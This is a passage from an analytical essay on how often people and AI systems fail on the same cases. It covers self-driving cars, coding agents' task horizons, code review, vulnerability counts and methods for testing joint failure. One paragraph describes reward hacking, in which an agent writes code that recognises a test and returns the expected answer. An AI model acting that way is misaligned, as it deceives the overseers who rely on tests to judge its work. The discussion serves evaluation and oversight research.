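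The two facts about Waymo are compatible because entering a closure without hitting anyone doesn't add an injury crash, so it doesn't change the 82% figure. Even if such mistakes did cause injuries, the average might barely change. Suppose closures make up 0.1% of the miles, and the cars' injury crash rate there is 50 times the human average. If their rate on all other miles is 82% below the human average, their overall rate would still be 77% below it. Workers inside a closure would face a much greater risk, but passengers and other road users would still be safer on average than with human drivers.

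Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with far fewer injuries than typical human drivers, so a few failures at freeway closures do not show that the cars are unsafe overall. A city that replaced them with typical human drivers would probably have more injury crashes. The ban on freeway driving is easier to justify than a general ban because the failures occurred on freeways. Most of the driving behind the low average injury rate was on city streets, and a good record there is weaker evidence of how the cars will respond to an unusual freeway closure.

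## Code assistants on unfamiliar code, long tasks and hidden flaws

Unlike a driver, a programmer who works with AI usually has time to think, can run the code in a test environment before anyone relies on it, and can often undo a bad change easily. The difficulty is how much of the AI's work there is to check. A *coding agent* is an AI system that reads files, writes code, runs it and fixes problems without a person directing each step. In late 2026, such agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the person increasingly describes the task at the start and reviews the result at the end.

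AI companies already work this way. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the figure. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours only reviewing would have about ten minutes for each hour that an agent ran. Running time is a poor guide to how much code there is to read, but few people could check all of it line by line.

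### How success falls as tasks get longer

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring these systems by the length of the tasks they can do, where length means the time a skilled person needs. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

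METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of the successful attempts, using a geometric mean. Each agent then tries each task six times, software scores the results, and METR fits a curve:

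log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's probability of success and t is the human time. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Every time t doubles, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), fall by the same proportion.

GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform*, a series of forum posts. These two points determine the curve, which implies that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 43%. The table shows the resulting predictions for GPT-5 and for a hypothetical system with the same β and a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

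| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5 | System with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 79% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 50% |

GPT-5's predicted success rate falls gradually, from 80% to 20% as tasks become 30 times as long, so the length of a task gives a programmer only a rough idea of whether an agent will complete it. Even with its long horizon, the hypothetical system fails on one in twenty tasks that take a person an hour. Someone who gave it ten of these a day would get a failure about every two days, and by then would have seen enough good results to stop looking for one.

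Time horizons have grown quickly. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached about five hours, and that less than three months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

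*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is at the top of the range that Cotra had thought likely.

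The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for the time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that METR had few long tasks and estimated most of their lengths. The January version of the task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the earlier data under a range of assumptions, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

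### Long tasks and hard cases

Time horizons are informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, and compared it with the time the task took people. The relationship was strong overall but almost disappeared between 2 and 30 minutes, where a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one.

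The link between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds at it may be peculiar to software. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between the two on questions about videos, and that other researchers found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks. These findings fit the mixed results in other subjects.

Long tasks may also be easy, and short ones hard. Copying data between two old systems might take a day, yet every competent programmer might get it right. Most of them might fail at a ten-minute change to the code that handles simultaneous payments. METR's human times come only from successful attempts, so a task that everyone completes in an hour counts as the same length as one that most people fail and the rest complete in an hour. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, the agents'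 horizons rose by 28% to 47%, because some tasks were harder for people than the times alone showed.

METR's records of failed human attempts could show more directly whether people and agents fail on the same tasks. But METR typically has only about four human attempts per task, too few to show reliably which tasks are hard. The published time horizons show that agents are more likely to fail on tasks that take people longer, but don't measure how often both would fail.

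Long tasks are hard to oversee, even if people could do them without mistakes, because they usually produce more code, involve more decisions and take longer to review. An agent is therefore most likely to fail on the work that is hardest to review, and the reviewer has less chance of fixing that work than of getting it right by doing the task from scratch.

### What running the agent again can catch

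One cheap way to look for mistakes is to give an agent the same task several times and compare the results. This works if the agent's mistakes vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme at Anthropic, measured how much they do. The researchers split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the part of an agent's error that stays the same in every run, and *variance* is the part that changes between runs. The researchers call the share of error due to variance *incoherence*. Suppose two agents have to choose how long a program should wait for a reply, and the right answer is 10 seconds. One always chooses 14, and the other chooses 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first agent's error is all bias (incoherence 0) and the second's is all variance (incoherence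 1). Comparing two runs of the same agent would expose the second agent's mistake half the time, when its two choices differ, but would never expose the first agent's.

Hägele and colleagues tested four families of models from mid-2025 on multiple-choice questions, safety questions and coding problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in public software projects. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. Larger models were not reliably more consistent in their mistakes. If newer agents behave the same way, comparing repeated runs should be most informative on long tasks, which people also have the most trouble reviewing. However, the finding concerns the make-up of the error, not its size, and some of the error was still bias, which repeated runs would not reveal.

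METR's results give less reason for optimism. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of tasks, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had had a 50% chance of success, all six would have had the same outcome on only 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems. Repeated runs all had the same outcome for 83% of system-task pairs, compared with about 60% if only the system's ability and the task's length had mattered.

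Repeated attempts can raise the success rate only so far when an agent fails the same tasks every time. Suppose an agent gets six attempts at each task, and a perfect test picks out any attempt that works. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would solve 98% of the tasks. If it always succeeded on a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had the same 50% chance per attempt on the rest, it would solve only 66%.

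Both sets of results can be right, because an agent may fail at a task every time but in different ways. If it produces six broken repairs that differ, the differences are a useful warning and a person can take over, but choosing one of the six won't fix the code. If all six contain the same mistake, there is no such warning. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, programs written by different coding tools often shared one geometry mistake, so switching tools would not always have helped.

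Hägele and colleagues point out that repetition may not be possible if the agent's actions are irreversible. A company can have an agent generate a report six times and compare the versions, but it can't do the same with a task that permanently deletes customer records.

### Code that is new to the agent

Public software projects are familiar to a language model, which has usually trained on a great deal of public code. A company's private code may contain tools and conventions that exist nowhere else, so it is new to the agent. The company's own programmers may have worked on it for years. Their mistakes should therefore overlap less with the agent's, which makes them better at catching its errors.

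Most tests do not separate unfamiliar code from other difficulties. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Work inside a company depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and its success is harder to define. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its own researchers give to agents. A task counts as a success only if the agent finished it without anyone stepping in.

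| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates rose a lot in seven months, though The Rundown AI notes that the researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. The rates are still far below what METR's horizons would suggest. The hypothetical system with a 40-hour horizon should succeed on about 89% of three-hour tasks and 82% of six-hour ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap by comparing the lengths of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The length extrapolated from METR's results was 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times a similar figure from Google. Naam concludes that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

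Part of the gap comes from how each side counts. OpenAI's figure leaves out every task that succeeded after a person helped. METR's professionals are new to each task and take longer than an employee who knows the code, so the same job counts as longer on METR's scale. Naam's METR figures are also extrapolations from a separate index of AI ability, because METR had not measured all the models directly. These differences could explain a good deal of the gap, but a factor of 33 is large, and messy work in private code probably accounts for some of it.

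Success also varies widely within OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents there succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model. Both kinds of work involve the company's own systems, so private code can't be the whole explanation. Checking a run may be more routine or easier to describe in full.

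### Experienced developers on their own projects

In an older experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affected developers working on code they knew well. Sixteen developers of mature open-source projects listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

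That result describes the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reports a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

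METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants did not submit some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took.

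Both experiments mainly measured time, so neither shows whether AI made developers overlook more mistakes. A developer could work faster by checking less, or take longer because the AI's code needed careful correction. The follow-up shows that it is becoming difficult to observe how developers perform unaided. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a developer who missed a flaw in an agent's code would have written the same flaw themselves.

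### Reviewing what an agent wrote

Automated tests catch many faults, but only the kinds somebody thought to test for. Human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing poor code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

These problems are fairly visible, however. A maintainer can easily see that a change ignores the project's usual style, but code that lacks a security check may look normal. The rejection rate therefore doesn't show how many serious flaws remained in the half that the maintainers would have accepted. To find out, researchers would have to give reviewers changes with known flaws, some obvious and some subtle, without telling them which was which.

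An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, for example by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people examine the suspicious runs before METR publishes a score. A programmer who accepts a change because all the tests pass doesn't check for reward hacking, so the tests are a weaker safeguard than they seem, especially if the agent also wrote them.

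Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's data from the first part of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This suggests that people often rescue agents that would otherwise have failed, though some interventions may only have answered a question or clarified the goal. The data can't show when people should have intervened but didn't, because a task could still count as a success if neither the agent nor the researcher noticed a flaw.

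As agents take over more of a task, the reviewer sees less of how the result came about. The Rundown AI relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer has to judge Claude's diagnosis and its choice of tests, which is much the same position Bainbridge's plant operators were in. Reproducing the original fault and trying the repair on it gives the engineer an independent check, but an engineer who is convinced by reading the agent's explanation may be repeating its mistake, which would be automation bias. The engineer also needs debugging skill, the area in which Shen and Tamkin's programmers lagged furthest after learning with an assistant.

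A small flaw can affect a lot of other work before anyone finds it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Software has the same kind of dependencies, so a wrong sign in a shared component can affect every program that uses it. Any mathematician could check the published manuscripts for errors, but code inside a company may have only one reviewer.

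People are probably a better check on whether the work was worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI in METR's newest tests, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers likewise criticised their agents' research judgement. Developers can train a model intensively on problems where software can check the answer, such as most coding exercises, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. So people may still notice that an agent has solved the wrong problem, even if they could not have written its solution.

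### Flaws that people had missed

AI also finds mistakes in code that people have already reviewed. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) had been recorded that year, more than twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

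A large rise in recorded flaws doesn't necessarily mean that software is getting worse, because AI may be finding existing flaws that programmers wrote and human reviewers overlooked. These finds are rescues, in which AI catches what people missed. The count leaves out joint failures, which the AI system missed too. Some of the new records may concern code that an agent wrote and a person approved. Those flaws got past both the agent and its reviewer, even though another AI system found them later, and the total doesn't separate them from older human mistakes.

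The count also can't provide a rescue rate, because nobody knows how many flaws people had overlooked. If AI found 60,000 of them, the rate would be 30% if people had overlooked 200,000 in total, but 6% if they had overlooked a million. The flaws still hidden may be the ones that are hardest for both people and AI to find.

Still, we have good reasons to expect AI to do well here. People miss flaws partly because they get tired, skip code that looks routine, or can't keep enough of a large program in mind. An AI system can examine every file, pursue many suspicions at once and often confirm a flaw by running the code. The evidence is usually all there, as with a mathematical problem, so more computing can reduce the number of flaws that both people and AI miss. More computing will help less when a program correctly implements a wrong specification, because nothing in the code conflicts with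 the specification.

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Clubic reports that the share of recorded vulnerabilities exploited by attackers has stayed near 1.4%. Because the number of recorded vulnerabilities has more than doubled, the number exploited has too, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

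## How to measure joint failure on hard cases

Records of ordinary use seldom show how often a person and an AI system fail on the same case, because they usually contain one decision per case, which the person made with the AI system's output in view. Without a test that collects separate answers from each, people tend to multiply the two error rates, which assumes that the errors are independent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that evaluators should judge AI by how reliably people and AI catch hazards together, which depends on their making different mistakes. But the paper's example also assumes independence, so a researcher who spots 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI system that spots 70% would together miss 6%. Without that assumption, the same two figures are compatible with any joint failure rate from zero to 20%.

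### Fixing the case mix

A test should start with the cases people will face. A hospital could take every scan from randomly chosen days over a year, instead of using a teaching collection full of memorable patients. That sample gives the case mix, p(x). According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), machine-learning researchers usually assume that somebody has already collected the data, while safety engineers specify what data they need, study how a first batch varies, and then often revise the specification.

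Testers should choose the mix of cases before they see any results, because dropping awkward cases afterwards can change the outcome. Shi and colleagues, who compared people and models on questions about AI oversight, removed two datasets they had already accepted. They disclosed this because such removals make results hard to reproduce.

Each case also needs a correct answer from a source other than the person or the AI system. Shi and colleagues required answer keys that were at least 90% accurate, which may be good enough for comparing averages but not for counting rare joint failures. Suppose a person and an AI system are both wrong on 1% of cases, and 2% of the answers in a yes-or-no key are wrong. On most of the mislabelled cases, both are right but are scored as wrong. The measured joint failure rate is then almost 3%, about three times the true rate.

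Looking up the right answer only when the person and the AI system disagree would save money, but it would miss the cases where both give the same wrong answer, which the test is meant to find. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports a test of two AI agents on 82,332 triage cases. Each agent was wrong on 19% to 20% of the cases. Both were wrong on 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The agents agreed on 57% of the cases the combined system got wrong.

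### Three results for every case

Testers need the person's unaided answer, the AI system's answer and the person's aided answer for the same cases. The first two give the joint failure rate, and the aided answer shows what happens once the person sees the output. Shi and colleagues' data show why an average of aided answers is not enough. In one of their conditions, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, one of the models they tested, in random order and with reasons:

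| Questions | People right, unaided | People right, aided |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,957 | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Those Sonnet got right alone | 76% | 84% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong alone | 37% | 21% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. The share of questions that both the person and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22% to almost 28%. Another form of help, in which Google's Gemini split each question into smaller parts, raised average accuracy to 64.5% but had a similar effect on the questions Gemini got wrong. Shi and colleagues had no record of assigning people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may account for some of these results.

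Small differences in procedure can also distort the comparison. On the factual questions, Shi and colleagues initially had 7.3 unaided answers per question but only about 3.2 aided ones, because of leftover data. They scored the majority answer, which is more accurate in larger groups, so help appeared to make people worse when it had not. On the cultural questions, their software discarded 26% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in unexpected formats, but only 0.1% of the answers from one aided group, whose screen restricted what people could type. The researchers corrected both problems.

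Testers also have to decide what to do when someone answers "unsure". *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at spotting synthetic images. The correlation between people's correctness and any one model's was only 0.26 to 0.34, but this excludes "unsure" answers. People are probably unsure most often about the hardest images, so the low correlation may not hold for those. Asking for both a best guess and a confidence rating would keep these images in the comparison.

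The AI system should receive only the information that existed before the person would have acted. Otherwise it may get credit for repeating the person's suspicions, as Epic's first sepsis model did. For a scan, testers can freeze the patient's record when the radiologist opens the image. For a driving system, they can cut off the sensor data at the last moment when braking would still have prevented the crash.

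Because an AI system's answers vary between runs, testers should run it several times on each case to estimate how often it fails on that case. When the developer releases a new version, testers can repeat these runs with little effort and reuse the unaided human answers. They need to collect new aided answers, though, because people may respond differently to a system that makes different mistakes.

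### Who decides which cases are hard

To measure how hard a case is, testers need unaided answers from many people. These people should not be the ones being tested. Suppose every case is equally difficult and each reader has a 20% chance of getting any one wrong. If testers label a case hard when at least two of five readers miss it, 26% of the cases will get that label by chance alone. Those five readers will have been wrong 45% of the time on the "hard" cases and 11% of the time on the others, but a new group of readers would be wrong 20% of the time on both.

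In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) avoided a similar problem when studying joint failures among accurate readers. They ranked people by accuracy on a random half of the items and measured failures on the other half. Their reanalysis of a forecasting tournament also suggests having readers work separately. After adjusting for the difficulty of each question, pairs of forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were both wrong 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Teams may not have been assigned at random, but communication could plausibly have spread mistakes.

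Ten labellers per case give only a rough measure. If half of all competent readers would miss a case, the number of misses among ten labellers could easily be from two to eight. With 50 labellers, it would usually be between 18 and 32. A handful of labellers is therefore enough to separate broad groups of easy and hard cases, but not to rank individual ones.

Using language models instead would be much cheaper, but they are poor at estimating how hard questions are for people. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models exam questions with the correct answers, asked them to rate how hard each question was for students, and compared the ratings with real students' results. The rank correlation averaged 0.28 across four exams and only 0.13 on 667 medical licensing questions, each tried by more than 300 medical students. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged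 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34.

The models' mistakes were no better a guide to which questions students found hard. Among the third of medical questions that students found hardest, more than 90% of the models solved 70%. When the researchers asked models to answer as weak students, their accuracy barely changed. Averaging the difficulty ratings that models gave while playing weak, average and strong students raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47, which is still too low to decide which cases count as hard.

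*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) reports a similar result for ten models on 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam. The best models ranked the questions by difficulty moderately well, but the models systematically underestimated difficulty and did worse on questions with images. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models' answers preserve the human order of difficulty much better in some subjects and tests than in others. Newer models may do better, but testers would need human labels to find out.

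Using a model to rate difficulty would also bias a test of joint failure. If a model rates a question as hard partly because models have trouble with it, the "hard" group will contain too many of the AI system's failures and too few of the person's.

Models can still help with the search for hard cases. If 5% of cases are hard, finding 500 of them means examining about 10,000, and ten labels for each would take 100,000 readings. Testers could use model ratings, disagreements between doctors and delayed diagnoses to pick out likely hard cases, then have people label those along with a random sample of the rest. They would then need to weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection. Without the random sample, the test would miss hard cases that nobody had suspected. Brant and colleagues likewise recommend using models to screen questions but treating people's results as the authority.

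### Wrong outputs and the nursing study

If an AI system is right 95% of the time, it will make only about ten mistakes in a test of 200 cases. That is too few to show how people respond to its mistakes, so testers should add more cases that the system gets wrong. Mistakes the system made on real cases are better than invented ones, which may be easier or harder to notice.

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe a method built around this idea, Joint Activity Testing. People work through increasingly challenging cases with an AI tool that does well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. The testers report the results for each level of AI performance separately. In one study, which the researchers published in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten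 past intensive-care patients. The study used four set-ups:

- no AI help
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- the patient's vital signs, with AI annotations marking the relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, and did well if they gave higher ratings to the patients who turned out to be emergencies. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect than predictions. The article gives no separate figure for mediocre predictions.

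The score can drop by more than 100% because it is the difference between nurses' average ratings of emergencies and of other patients. Suppose nurses working alone rate emergencies four points higher. The best predictions would widen that gap to between 6.1 and 6.7 points. The worst would shrink it to 0.2 points or reverse it to −0.8, meaning nurses would worry more about the safe patients than about the emergencies.

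A low rate of joint failure when people and AI work separately does not guarantee that people will catch the AI's mistakes when they work with it. The nurses without AI easily handled the cases that were difficult for the algorithm, so comparing nurses alone with the algorithm alone would have suggested that they had different weaknesses. But when nurses saw a misleading prediction alongside one of these routine cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

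These results do not show that the tool would harm patients on average. If every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, the tool would break even when good predictions were 1.4 to 2.3 times as common as bad ones, and a useful algorithm should far exceed that ratio. The study has only ten patients, so the result for each level of AI performance depends on a few of them, and one unusual patient could affect it. Nearly all the participants were students reading charts. Morey and colleagues say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but the study's dozen licensed nurses are too few to settle that.

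The three researchers who developed the method acknowledge that it is slow and expensive and requires expertise. They also warn against treating it as a way to find faults and patch them, because every test will miss some weaknesses and a patch can create new ones.

Testers should report results on novel cases separately from results on hard cases. To find novel cases, they can look for ones that arose after the AI system's training ended, that come from hospitals or roads absent from its training data, or that are of a kind local staff have never seen. They should record whether each case is new to the person, the AI system or both, and report each group separately. Otherwise, good results on cases new only to the AI system, where a person can step in, could hide bad results on cases new to both.

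### Retesting people after months of use

A test on the day a tool arrives can't detect deskilling. Participants should read a set of cases unaided before they start using the tool, then read a different set of similar difficulty unaided several months later. Colleagues without the tool should read the same sets at the same times, and a random draw should decide who gets the tool first.

Such a test needs hundreds of readings. Suppose people get 60% of hard cases right before using the tool and 50% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, testers need about 380 hard-case readings before and 380 after, or 19 doctors reading 20 hard cases each time. To compare the doctors' change with that of colleagues, they need about 760 readings per group each time. These figures assume independent readings, so a real test would need somewhat more. Testers can then check how many of the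 newly missed cases the AI system also gets wrong.

### What each measure hides

The table below gives invented results for a realistic mix of 10,000 cases, 5% of them hard. The *harm rate* is the share of cases a person gets wrong with AI help, out of those they get right without it.

| | 500 hard cases | 9,500 other cases | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, unaided | 200 | 285 | 485 |
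| AI wrong | 150 | 190 | 340 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Right unaided, wrong aided | 33 | 46 | 79 |
| Joint failure rate | 20% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Excess joint failure | 1.7 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Phi | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Rescue rate | 50% | 96% | 77% |
| Harm rate | 11% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The joint failure rate matters most for safety, but it doesn't show why the failures occur. A rate of 1.1% could come from two accurate parties with the same weaknesses, or from two less accurate ones that rarely make the same mistakes. The overall rate also hides how concentrated the failures are, since hard cases make up 5% of the work but produce 100 of the 110 joint failures.

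Excess joint failure measures the overlap, but it hides how common the failures are. It is almost the same for hard cases as for the others, although joint failures are 200 times as common among the hard ones. It can even rise while safety improves. Beaumaster and Schrater had language models work out which of two hint conventions each player was using in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They then counted how often three copies of a model were all wrong about the same player, when the model had some evidence to go on:

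| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | about 60 |

Joint failures fell by almost half, but the expected rate fell much faster, so the excess rose more than tenfold. The more accurate model was safer, but by much less than its accuracy suggested. Beaumaster and Schrater found that most of the overlap occurred because some players were harder to read than others.

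Phi has a fixed scale, but agreement on easy cases can raise it. The rescue rate is closer to what a user needs to know, but it assumes the person would accept the correction. It can also look good overall because the AI system catches careless slips on easy cases.

The harm rate measures how often people who would have been right on their own get the answer wrong with the tool. A tool that everyone ignores would have a harm rate of zero, so testers should also report the rescue rate, the share of wrong unaided answers that become right with help.

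It is also the hardest of these measures to estimate, because a person who has already answered a case without help can't come to it fresh with help. If one group works unaided and another aided, testers learn only the difference in accuracy. Suppose 60% of answers on hard cases are right without help and 50% with it. Those averages would result if the tool spoiled 10% of the answers and corrected none, but also if it spoiled 50% and corrected 40%.

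Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez studied this problem in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), for tools that narrow a person's choice to a short list of answers. They could estimate the harm using only people's unaided answers if they made an assumption that no experiment can verify. Under a weaker assumption, which an experiment can check, they could only bound the harm.

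People could instead answer alone and then see the advice, as the doctors in the study of CORA did. This shows exactly which answers change, but committing to an answer first may make people more resistant to advice than they would be at work. The same people could also read the same cases twice, weeks apart, with help only once. Some answers would change even without help, so some people should read the cases unaided both times. If 6% of right answers turn wrong in the unaided group and 14% do among people who get help, the tool probably accounts for about eight percentage points.

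The share of people who follow wrong advice can overstate how much harm the advice does. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people adopted wrong AI suggestions 61% of the time on questions where the AI had low confidence. Those who rejected the wrong suggestions were right only 29% of the time, so many of the people who followed them would probably have been wrong anyway.

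### When the overlap is concentrated in the hardest cases

Phi, excess joint failure and the rescue rate for the whole mix depend only on the totals, so they can't show where the joint failures occur. Here is the program from the previous example next to another with the same number of mistakes:

| | Program in the example | Alternative program |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, all cases | 340 | 340 |
| Both wrong, all cases | 110 | 110 |
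| Phi, all cases | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Both wrong, hard cases | 100 (20%) | 40 (8%) |
| Both wrong, other cases | 10 (0.1%) | 70 (0.7%) |
| Rescue rate, hard cases | 50% | 80% |

The programs look identical in a summary of all cases, but the alternative is a much better check on hard cases. A buyer would want to know this if errors on hard cases cause the most harm.

*Tail dependence* is a tendency for extremes to occur together, which here means that the hardest cases for people are also the hardest for the AI system. To look for it, testers measure what share of the hardest 5% of cases for people are also among the hardest 5% for the AI system, then repeat this with the hardest 1%, and so on. If the share falls towards zero, people and the AI system have different worst cases. If it levels off well above zero, they share some of their worst cases, however narrowly testers define them.

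An ordinary correlation can't distinguish these two patterns. In the usual bell-curve model of two difficulty scores with a correlation of 0.5, the shared portion is about 24% for the hardest 5% of cases and 13% for the hardest 1%, and it keeps falling as the cutoff gets stricter. In a model with the same correlation but more extreme values (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), the shared portion is about 36% for the hardest 5% and 33% for the hardest 1%, and it levels off at 31%.

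Few tests have enough cases to follow the pattern that far, since the hardest 1% of 1,000 cases is only ten. Testers can instead group the cases by the share of labellers who missed them, for example 0–10%, 10–30%, 30–60% and more than 60%, and plot the joint failure rate for each group. A second line for the AI system's own failure rate shows whether the system also gets worse as cases get harder for people. Imprecise difficulty labels make both lines look too flat, because some easy cases are grouped with hard ones and vice versa.

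### How many cases a test needs

The joint failure rate can be above zero even when a test turns up no joint failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. If the rate were above that bound, more than 95% of such tests would have at least one joint failure.

| Result on hard cases | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
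|---|---|---|
| 0 joint failures in 50 | 0% | 6% |
| 2 in 50 | 4% | 12% |
| 0 in 300 | 0% | 1% |
| 0 in 3,000 | 0% | 0.1% |

If 2 of 50 hard cases are joint failures, the true rate could be three times the observed 4%. Random sampling makes this problem worse because it yields few hard cases. If 5% of the mix is hard, 1,000 random cases include about 50 hard ones. If the true joint failure rate on hard cases is 20%, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points.

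*Stratified sampling* means choosing how many cases to take from each group, then weighting the results to match the real mix. Suppose testers take 500 hard cases and 500 others, and the joint failure rate on the others is 0.1%, as in the earlier example:

| Sample of 1,000 | Standard error, hard cases | Standard error, whole mix |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.7 points | 0.33 points |
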